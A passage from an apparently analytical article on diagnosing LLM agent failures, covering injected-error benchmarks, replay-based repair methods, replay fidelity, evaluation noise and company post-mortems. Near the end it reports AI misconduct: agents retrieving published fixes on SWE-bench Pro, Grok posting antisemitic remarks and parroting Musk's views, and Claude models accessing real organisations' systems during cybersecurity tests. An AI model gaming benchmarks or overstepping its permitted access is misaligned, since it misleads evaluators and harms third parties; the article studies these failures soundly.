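The larger problem is that injecting an error changes the log in ways a natural mistake would not. Xu and Gao (2026) explain in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that the benchmark adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and this instruction influences the reasoning the agent writes for that step. They examined two systems whose logs include the agents' reasoning: ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household tasks, and smolagents.

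In one ALFAgent run, the task is to put a cellphone in a desk. At the step with the injected error, the agent argues that a cellphone is much the same kind of thing as a CD and picks up a CD. In another run, it says that the book it needs "has been accounted for", although the previous step included a note that the book wasn't there. In a third, its only reasoning is that it is in a repetitive loop.

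Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in each step. It scores each step without using the task or the other steps, then picks the step with the highest score. On tasks that were not in its training data, and given only the agents' reasoning, it found all 311 errors in ALFAgent and 95.2% of the 3,276 in smolagents. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors. The words that counted most towards an error included "already", "so" and "now". With stock phrases such as "repetitive loop" deleted, the classifier still found 98.4% of the errors.

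The classifier can't have detected that the book was missing, because that information was in a different step. A classifier can therefore score perfectly on these runs without comparing steps, which is the main thing a developer needs an attribution tool to do. Xu and Gao acknowledge that some mistakes may be plain enough for a careful reader to catch from the step alone. That seems true of the argument about the CD, but it isn't true of the claim about the book.

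ALFAgent's logs mark the injected error in another way. The agent records no reasoning after the injection, so the last step with reasoning is the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. To test whether models rely on this, Xu and Gao had another language model write plausible reasoning for all the later steps, leaving the error where it was. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 fell by 4.2 points and that of Claude Sonnet 5 by 9.0. None of the answers that had correctly named the step where reasoning used to stop moved to the new last step with reasoning, so these two models had evidently not been using this clue.

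Models trained on the benchmark's labels learned to locate errors by where the recorded reasoning stopped. Xu and Gao trained two open models on ALFAgent runs, and both found at least 99.7% of the errors in runs from other tasks. When the steps after the error also contained reasoning, the larger model lost 31 to 36 points and the smaller one lost 98 to 99. The smaller model would have looked far better than GPT-4.1 on a leaderboard, but it would be useless on ordinary logs, where agents keep recording their reasoning after a mistake.

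A step's position is also a strong clue in much of the collection. Always naming the final step or the one before it, whichever works better for the system, is right for 51.4% of the 6,257 text runs in *Who&When Pro*. But the same rule is right for only 2 of 311 in ALFAgent, so a benchmark that lacks one clue can still contain another strong one.

### Injected errors, natural errors and the ranking of methods

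When an agent makes a mistake on its own, it usually gives the same sort of reasons as when it is right. The wording of the step may reveal little, and the reader has to compare the step with the rest of the run. A method that relies on wording should therefore do better on injected errors than on natural ones. Xu and Gao tested this on AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 injected and 55 natural failures where the task is to find the first faulty step.

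| Method | All 163 | Natural | Injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the internal activity of Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| Word classifier, one step at a time | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 have the same overall score, but a developer investigating real failures would be much better off with GPT-4.1. The probe comes first overall only because two thirds of the failures are injected. It leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 13.9 points on injected failures and trails it by 23.6 on natural ones. If *w* is the share of injected failures, the two methods tie when:

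13.9w = 23.6(1 − w)

This gives a *w* of about 63%. The benchmark's actual share is 66%, so a slightly different mix would have put DeepSeek first.

The injection may not explain the whole difference. All the programming failures in AFTraj are injected, while most of the tool-using agents' failures are natural, so injected and natural failures also differ in subject. Among the 68 failures of tool-using agents, the word classifier's advantage on injected errors shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5, which could be due to chance.

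Xu and Gao therefore ran another test on 468 failures of tool-using agents. One classifier used the words of each step, and another used only features such as the step's position, its length and which agent or tool had produced it. The word-based classifier found 64.2% of injected errors and the other found 44.6%, so injected errors seem to have recognisable wording even within one subject. On natural errors, the word-based classifier found 58.1% and the other found 63.1%. Since many natural errors can be found without using the text, a probe like the one Zheng and colleagues trained could be relying on similar features.

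The choice of score can hide a difference as large as any of these. Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents in a conversation were at fault, uses a version of the F1 score that gives partial credit for naming some of the right agents. On 600 conversations, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. A rule that blames every agent scored 49.2%, though it doesn't help a developer decide which agent to repair. When Xu and Gao counted only answers that named exactly the right agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the rule scored 1.5%.

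## Rerunning a failed agent with one action changed

Replay lets a developer see what would have happened if one step of a failed run had gone differently, instead of guessing from the log. The developer restores the run to an earlier state, changes one thing and lets the agents continue, generating everything after the change anew. This is the replacement test applied to a system that takes many steps.

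### Testing a diagnosis on the run itself

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, turned to replay after checking some of the expert labels in Who&When. They reviewed 29 of its runs and judged the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In 9, the agents had abandoned one plan and started another, and each attempt could contain its own mistake, so several corrections might have saved the run. In 5, two agents had both made mistakes. In one run, for example, the orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In 7, there was no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the runs with clear labels and 7% of those with uncertain labels.

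Ma and colleagues split a log into attempts, with a new attempt starting wherever the team of agents makes a new plan. For each attempt, a language model names a suspected error and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that step. The system then continues from the edited message three times. The researchers had to collect new failed runs because the published logs don't hold enough information to restore the system's state.

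The Magentic-One team succeeded in 17.6% of reruns on tasks from Who&When and 27.5% on an easier set. A second system, which solves maths problems, succeeded in 49.0%. These are percentages of reruns, not of failed tasks. Each Who&When task had three or four edited attempts, so the share of tasks repaired at least once could be higher.

A diagnosis counted as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeeded. It counted as refuted if the agents carried out the edit but still failed and made little progress. Of 234 diagnoses tested on Magentic-One, 49 were validated, 46 refuted and 16 partly validated. The other 123 were unresolved, usually because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction.

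One refuted diagnosis was that the web agent had failed to find a file of train passenger numbers. The agent followed the new instruction to open the file, but it had already opened it in the original run, and the reruns failed too. In an unsettled case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link. The web agent had no tool for jumping there and scrolled down one page instead, so the rerun didn't test the diagnosis.

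### Success on a second try

Some failed runs would succeed on a second try with nothing changed, and a plain repair rate counts them as successes for the diagnosis. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable agent teams are by repeating 54 successful runs from three agent frameworks, three times each with the same settings. At least one repetition failed for 39 of the 54 runs.

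They also restarted 536 failed runs from the beginning, without any advice, and gave each up to three attempts. This repaired 6.9% of them. Asking the team to reflect on its failed answer first repaired 4.3%, and adding a critic repaired 3.7%, so the extra advice didn't help.

Luan and colleagues' own method checks for symptoms such as repeated actions or a broken constraint, returns to the suspicious step and tells the agent what to correct. It repaired 20% of the failures in a single attempt. Going back to a random step without this guidance repaired 3.7%, so most of the gain didn't come from replay alone. But the two methods differed in both the choice of step and the advice, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

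### Subtracting a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, remove second-try successes from the score itself. Their benchmark tests how well a model can diagnose another agent's failure. The model reads the whole failed run, then names one step *t* and one replacement action *a′*. A program restores the state before that step and executes *a′* instead of the agent's original action *a*. The same agent then continues by itself, and the program repeats this five times. It also makes five continuations from the same state with the original action, which serve as the placebo. The score, called causal repair, is:

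causal repair = (successes after *a′* ÷ 5) − (successes after *a* ÷ 5)

The agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop, where a program checks the final refunds, stock and emails against the correct result. The replacement action can't contain much advice, because the benchmark deletes or shortens any free text in it.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued several refunds, sent an email at step 43 and finished at step 44. Only the email failed the check. The table shows four of the thirteen diagnoses.

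| Model | Step | Replacement action | Successes after it | Successes with placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

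Gemini replaced a correct refund, so every continuation failed. The placebo at step 42 repeated the correct refund and let the agent write a new email, and three of the five continuations succeeded. The placebo at step 43 repeated the faulty email, and only one continuation recovered. The same agent can therefore have very different chances of recovering at neighbouring steps, so each diagnosis needs a placebo at its own step.

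Five continuations are a small sample for judging one diagnosis. If Fable's three successes had been distributed at random among the ten continuations, all three would have been in the repaired group about 1 time in 12. The benchmark's averages over many failures are more reliable.

Those averages cover 62 failures. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and rarely recovered when restarted just before its first irreversible action. Restarts at that point succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. When the agent was restarted at random steps and repeated its original action, it succeeded 27.7% of the time, so without the placebo, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have scored almost 28 points.

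Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. The ranking also depends on settings. The Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and at maximum effort Haiku scored +47.4, enough for fourth place.

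No model repaired 5 of the failures in any continuation. Some of these may have needed two corrections, while the benchmark allows one.

Always choosing the last step did well on some label-based benchmarks but works poorly here. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to intervene at the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. GPT-6 Astra came eighth in causal repair but would have come first if the benchmark had rewarded models for naming the step that most other models chose. In a second track, where models watched runs live and could replace one action before it took effect, GPT-6.1 Sol scored only +30.6 on the same failures.

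All 62 failures come from small models in one simulation, and 41 come from a single model. A stronger agent succeeded on the first attempt at 92% of the tasks it tried, and none of its failures was stable enough to use. The scores may therefore be weak evidence of how easily a model could repair a strong agent's rarer failures.

### Dividing credit between steps

Changing one action at a time gives misleading totals when steps interact. Shah tests his method, Causal Agent Replay, on an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The method has the agent redo a step many times from the same state, rather than correcting the step, and measures how often the run still fails.

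His published total for this run, 0.91, implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides again. A fresh run then fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the chance of failure drops from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step leaves the first mistake in place, so the chance of failure drops to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, which exceeds the published total of 0.91.

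A harmless greeting before both steps would also have an effect of 0.91, because redrawing it redraws everything that follows. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is reliably different from zero and calls it the point of commitment. In the artificial run, this is the second step. Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest candidate, which would be the first step.

To share the credit, he estimates Shapley values. If the first step's mistake is the first one put back into a fresh run, it raises the chance of failure from 9% to 30%. If the other mistake is already there, it raises the chance from 30% to 100%. The exact share is:

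½ × 0.21 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.455

The second step's share is the same. His program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for a third step that had no influence. This confirms that the calculation works, but he tested the method only on artificial runs, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, divide the blame in the order in which things happened. They restart an agent from many points in its own failed run and estimate *V*, its chance of success from each point. A step's share of the blame is:

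share = (*V* before the step − *V* after the step) ÷ *V* at the start

The shares of blame in a failed run add up to 1. In the artificial run, the chance of success is 0.91 at the start, 0.70 after the first mistake and 0 after the second, so the first step gets 23% of the blame and the second gets 77%. These are the effects in one of the two orders that the Shapley value averages.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose three replacements for a step. The step scores 1 if at least one of them turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Among the replacements that work, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

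The table compares the four results for the artificial run, assuming the language model proposes a correct replacement for each step. The drops in *V* are in the same units as the other effects, before division by 0.91.

| Method | First step | Second step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw from each step onward | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |
| Drop in the chance of success | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
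| Yes-or-no score | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The yes-or-no score correctly shows that either correction would have been enough, but it doesn't divide the credit between them. Like any test of one repair at a time, it can also miss both steps when fixing the failure requires both corrections.

The score also has no control for lucky recoveries, and each step gets three chances. If the agent had a 20% chance of recovering by luck in each continuation, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, even if the replacement actions were useless. This problem doesn't arise when the later steps are ordinary code that always runs the same way.

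Bonagiri and colleagues report repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). On web research tasks, however, they had a language model predict whether the edited run would succeed instead of rerunning it. A manual check of such predictions confirmed 86% to 91% of the repairs. The prompt that produced the replacement actions also contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. On one set of web questions, the full method repaired only 21.9% of failures, and removing the answer from the prompt lowered performance by 21 percentage points. If both figures measure the same rate, nearly all of those repairs depended on the answer.

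Shen and colleagues studied agents that repair software, so they could check outcomes against real test results. In 17 of 47 failed runs by their main agent, a single drop in the chance of success accounted for at least half of the total loss. In one of these runs, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program. Nine of 32 continuations from before that step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it. In the other 30 runs, the chance of success declined over many steps, so asking for the decisive error would force a choice of one step when no single step was decisive.

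In the same study, four language models tried to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the steps they marked, the measured chance of success didn't drop. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 marked steps that were tested. Some of the steps with no drop may still contain real mistakes, since an agent can often recover from an error.

Measurements like these take a lot of computation, about 331 continuations per curve, and in simulated repetitions the full procedure found exactly the right step only 28% of the time. Researchers have therefore trained models on the results of replays, though the quality of those replays limits how well the models can predict. *AgenTracer* (2025) replaced agents' actions with correct ones, reran the tasks and used the results, together with planted errors, to train a small model that reads logs. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay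 Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) trained a program to predict which events would matter most in a replay. Its score for ranking those events in its top five rose from 0.73 to 0.93.

### Whether a replay matches the original run

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) showed that a restored state can look perfect and still be wrong. They used a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times and continued with a fixed program instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

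The five copies of each state matched one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The cause was the computer's random numbers. A program draws them from a long fixed list, and a number called the seed determines which list it uses. The snapshot didn't record how far down the list the original run had got, so every copy started again at the top. All five copies therefore had the same tool failures as one another, but these often differed from the original run's. When the researchers saved the position too, every copy matched the original. Rebuilding the state by repeating all the earlier actions with the same seed also worked.

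Comparing the copies with each other, an obvious way to check a replay, would have missed the problem every time. The final grade didn't reveal it either, because the program kept retrying failed tools and always ended with the same result. A language model might instead change its plan when a tool fails, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test this.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found that the number of usable replays depends heavily on what the tester compares. They reran the unchanged code recorded from 71 old failures in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. They replayed each failure twice with the random seed set once at the start and twice with the seed reset before every interaction, for a total of 284 replays.

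The strictest check required the printed output, the database changes and the final verdict to match the original. The number of cases that passed rose from 42 with the seed set once to 68 with repeated resets. Ignoring the printed output raised these figures to 66 and 70, shrinking the gap from 26 cases to 4. Most of the mismatches in the printed output came from the expiry times of login tokens, the codes that prove a user has logged in. The remaining 4 cases had real differences in the phone app's data.

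Dropping every run that fails the strict check would bias a study. When the seed was set once, none of the 20 runs that used several apps passed, so repair rates from the remaining runs would describe only the simpler tasks. When the seed was reset repeatedly, 18 of the 20 passed. Shen and colleagues also had to exclude runs, because only 70 of their 94 replayed exactly.

Even the strictest check can miss a difference that matters later. In one AppWorld case, both reconstructions passed it. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the current token and tried to change a playlist with the first token. The change succeeded in one reconstruction, where the tokens were different. It failed in the other because the repeated resets had made every login produce the same token, so logging out had cancelled the first token too. A developer testing a repair that involved logging out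 could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which reconstruction they used. Liu and Lu didn't measure how often this would change a diagnosis, and they studied one old version of AppWorld.

Some differences come from outside the system. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered with a page in the original run. Language models on a provider's servers can vary too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to one such model with the same seed, and none of the four comparisons matched. A model on servers they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls. Four comparisons are a very small sample, but they show that a fixed seed doesn't guarantee an exact replay.

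One proposed reporting standard covers any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history. The researcher should restore a working state from mid-run, change only the part of the history that the claim names, and let the same agent continue. The change might correct an earlier error, attribute the same text to a different source, substitute neutral text of equal length, or insert a known error. The report should also include a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unedited reference run. When exact agreement is impossible, the researcher can compare success rates over many continuations, with an acceptable difference fixed in advance.

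According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the earlier replay methods they discuss reports such a certificate, including those of Ma and colleagues, Shah, and Bonagiri and colleagues. Canale and Soulis meet part of the standard. Their simulation is deterministic, and before each intervention a program repeats all the earlier actions and checks that every observation is identical. The placebo starts from the same restored state as the repair, so if the restoration were slightly wrong, the comparison between them would still be fair, but the result might not apply to the original failure.

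### Repairs that leave the cause in place

Canale and Soulis use an example to explain why their score doesn't identify root causes. An agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy repairs the run, and so does entering the right amount, so both changes get full credit. This suits a supervisor who only wants this customer to get the right refund, but a developer who corrected only the amount would see the same mistake with the next customer.

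A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original fault. Luan and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the pages the agent retrieved didn't contain the observations. In a full rerun, the agent lacked them too, but it gave an answer of 30% based on general knowledge, said so, and passed the check. Under the two methods that added reflection or a critic, the agent said it couldn't determine the figure, and failed.

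Where a method finds a repair also depends on what it can edit. Ma and colleagues changed only the orchestrator's messages. A successful edit shows that a better instruction would have prevented the failure, but the web agent may still have made the original mistake. A failed edit doesn't rule out a mistake by the orchestrator either, since a second fault may remain.

To find out what to change permanently, the developer has to alter the component itself and rerun the system. Ma and colleagues did this on a small scale. They read the inconclusive cases and noticed that the web agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files. After they added a tool for the first and fixed the second, edits to the orchestrator's messages solved three of the inconclusive tasks. The original diagnoses may have been right, but the orchestrator's instructions couldn't work until the web agent could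 carry them out.

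## Model, scaffold or infrastructure: agent tests and company post-mortems

Ma and colleagues changed the web agent's tools but kept the same language model, and the agent completed some tasks it had previously failed. An agent's performance depends on the model, the scaffold around it, and the infrastructure, meaning the computers and serving software that run both. If a company announces that its new model scored 70%, that score also reflects the particular scaffold and infrastructure used in the test.

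The same question comes up when a product in daily use gets worse. Users see only the answers, so they depend on the company's post-mortem, its own account of the cause.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

Suppose one model scores 70% in scaffold A and another scores 60% in scaffold B. The gap could come from the models or from the scaffolds. A tester who runs both models in both scaffolds can split each score into parts, much as the DHS rallies did with cameras and matchers:

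score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + chance

The model effect is the difference between a model's average across all scaffolds and the overall average. The tester needs repeated runs to distinguish the interaction between model and scaffold from random variation.

Running every combination is expensive. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. All the runs used the same testing software, which removed one source of accidental differences. Surprisingly, more reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model think for longer, lowered accuracy in most runs.

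*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses a larger version of the leaderboard's data, with 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Many combinations are missing, but eight of the nine benchmarks share one scaffold, and a second shared scaffold links the ninth to the rest, so the effects of models and scaffolds can be separated only partly. The method is like ranking two chess players who never played each other by their results against a third.

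The comparison is reliable only if models and scaffolds hardly interact. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands into a computer, suggest that they sometimes do interact. The table gives scores published by the data company Snorkel AI. Terminus 2 is the benchmark's own scaffold, Gemini CLI is Google's product, and Claude Code is Anthropic's.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Gemini CLI | Claude Code |
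|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 65.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 65.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | – | 68.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads Opus 4.7 by 7.8 points in Terminus 2, but Opus leads by 3.1 points when each model runs in its maker's scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro also leads the newer Gemini model by 8.3 points in Terminus 2, but the two tie in Gemini CLI. Switching from Terminus 2 to Gemini CLI raised the newer model's score by 0.2 points. A tester who assumed the switch would have the same effect on Gemini 3 Pro would have added 0.2 points to its Terminus 2 score of 73.9% and predicted 74.1%. Its actual score in Gemini CLI was 65.8%.

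Each score has a margin of error of 2.5 to 3.3 points. If those are 95% margins, chance could explain Opus's lead of 3.1 points, but it would rarely produce an 8.3-point interaction. Oddly, however, the older Gemini model does much better in one scaffold, and a fault in one of the runs would look like an interaction.

### Scores that change with the computer

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources. The company ran it because its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official ones. Each task ran in a container, a sealed-off software environment with its own allowance of memory and processor time. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it went over the recommended allowance, while the official leaderboard's system let containers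 exceed it briefly.

Anthropic tried six settings, from strict enforcement of the limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the allowance and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to no limit.

Tripling the allowance prevented errors in 3.7% of tasks, but the success rate rose by only about 2 points, which could be chance. Most of the agents that had crashed weren't on the way to a solution. Removing the limit prevented errors in another 1.6% of tasks and raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because the extra memory let the agent use new approaches, such as installing large software packages. Counting crashes therefore overstates the benefit of tripling the allowance and understates the benefit of removing the limit.

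Resource limits can also change which model scores higher. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science tools, a reasonable approach that, under a tight limit, uses up the memory before they write any code. Others do the mathematics with what is already installed and succeed.

On SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Scores also vary by chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a version of SWE-bench, using three models and two scaffolds. They found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

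Benchmark maintainers have started to correct for this. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, and the largest gains came from tasks that had failed because of outdated software, mismatched resources or unclear specifications. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1 points higher, a bigger difference than most of the gaps between models on the leaderboard. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set resources, gave every task eight hours, and required rerunning the tests after any change to an agent's resources.

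An environment can also inflate an agent's score. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro, the agent had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. After Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted the internet, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and that of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and changing the model or the scaffold would not properly fix a failure on those tasks.

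### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. These complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones until they became more frequent late in the month. Anthropic eventually found three infrastructure faults, which it described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16%. The second was a wrong setting that occasionally made a model produce very unlikely text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. It sometimes caused the system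 to leave the most probable next word out of the options it chose from.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the faults affected different models on different machines at overlapping times. According to the company's status notice, quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2025), one problem lasted from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September. One user might therefore get strange characters while another got slightly poor answers and a third noticed nothing.

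Evaluations missed the first fault in its early weeks, when it affected only 0.8% of requests. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, the average score would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, well within the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which further hides the damage. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about.

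The first two faults were fairly easy to isolate once engineers looked at the right machines, because each involved a recent change that they could correct or undo. According to a FAUN.dev timeline, they reversed the bad setting on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, although the routing fix took two more weeks to reach every cloud service.

The compiler fault was harder to find because it appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. An older workaround for another bug had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround in August. They withdrew the affected code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 as affected until 12 September.

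Anthropic attributed the reported problems to "infrastructure bugs alone". Undoing a change on live traffic is a replacement test, and it supports the claim that these bugs caused problems. The claim that they were the only cause is harder to support, because it requires ruling out other causes for every complaint. The late discovery about Opus 3 shows how easily investigators can stop too soon.

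### A coding agent that got worse

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the system around the model.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
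| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first was a deliberate tradeoff. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, and the company thought this worthwhile until users disagreed. The tests could measure the drop in quality but not how much it would matter to users. The test result also conflicts with Kapoor and Stroebl's finding that more effort usually lowered accuracy, so a developer can't assume that the best setting in one scaffold is the best in another.

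The second change was meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

This bug passed human and automated code reviews, component tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and few testers are likely to wait that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find, one by suppressing the bug in most command-line sessions, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When the company later reran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code and gave it all the relevant code to read, Opus 4.7 found the bug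 but Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and used a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and 3% is close to the level at which it advises scepticism. But presumably only the instructions differed in this comparison, and both models showed the same drop, so the result deserves more trust than a 3-point gap on a public leaderboard.

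Developers who called the models directly, without Claude Code, were not affected. That is good evidence against a fault in the models, and outsiders could have made the same comparison. Willison (2026) concluded that the models were not at fault. This seems right, though the model did contribute to the third change. Anthropic wrote the instruction because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy.

Some users didn't accept the explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that people felt Anthropic had dismissed weeks of complaints, and quoted one who appreciated the post-mortem but didn't trust it to cover every issue. Their suspicion is understandable, because neither the company's tests nor its employees' daily use reproduced the problems at first.

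### Grok's instructions and the model that followed them

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI paused the chatbot's replies that evening. In a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot. xAI said the update had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model".

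The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that an update put an outdated instruction into Grok's system prompt, which led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI said it had run experiments to find the responsible lines and quoted them, but gave no figures. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI also removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

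The dates fit this account fairly well. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the worst posts came the next day. The end of the episode is weaker evidence, because the 16 hours ran out on the afternoon of 8 July and xAI paused the replies that evening. Another possible cause is a change to Grok's public instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the previous weekend xAI had changed them to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek thought Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed as well.

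If xAI's experiments did show that the posts stopped when it removed the lines, then the instruction made a difference, but the model may have made one too. The model produced the praise for Hitler, which an instruction to match the tone of a conversation doesn't contain. A model that refused to produce it would have prevented the harm even with the same instruction in place. To show that the failure was independent of the model, xAI would have had to give the same instructions and posts to other models and get similar results. Its explanation doesn't indicate that it tried this.

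xAI's wording is defensible because the model was the same the day before, and people normally call whatever changed the cause, just as they blame a fire on a dropped match and not on the oxygen. An engineer who has to stop the posts within the hour should also look for the latest change first. But the model remains in place after the repair and will receive other bad instructions.

Grok's record suggests that this is a practical concern. In May 2025 xAI had blamed an employee's unauthorised change when the bot brought false claims about white South Africans into unrelated conversations. After the July posts, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes the model at least as much as its instructions. A week later, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI reported new problems with Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and repeated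 a viral joke from the July affair. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or the company had said. xAI changed the prompts again. That may have been the quickest remedy, but the model had looked up those opinions because of its own reasoning about whose views it ought to share.

### An attribution that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's next large investigation reversed its first conclusion. In July 2026 the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model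 alignment failure", on the grounds that the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

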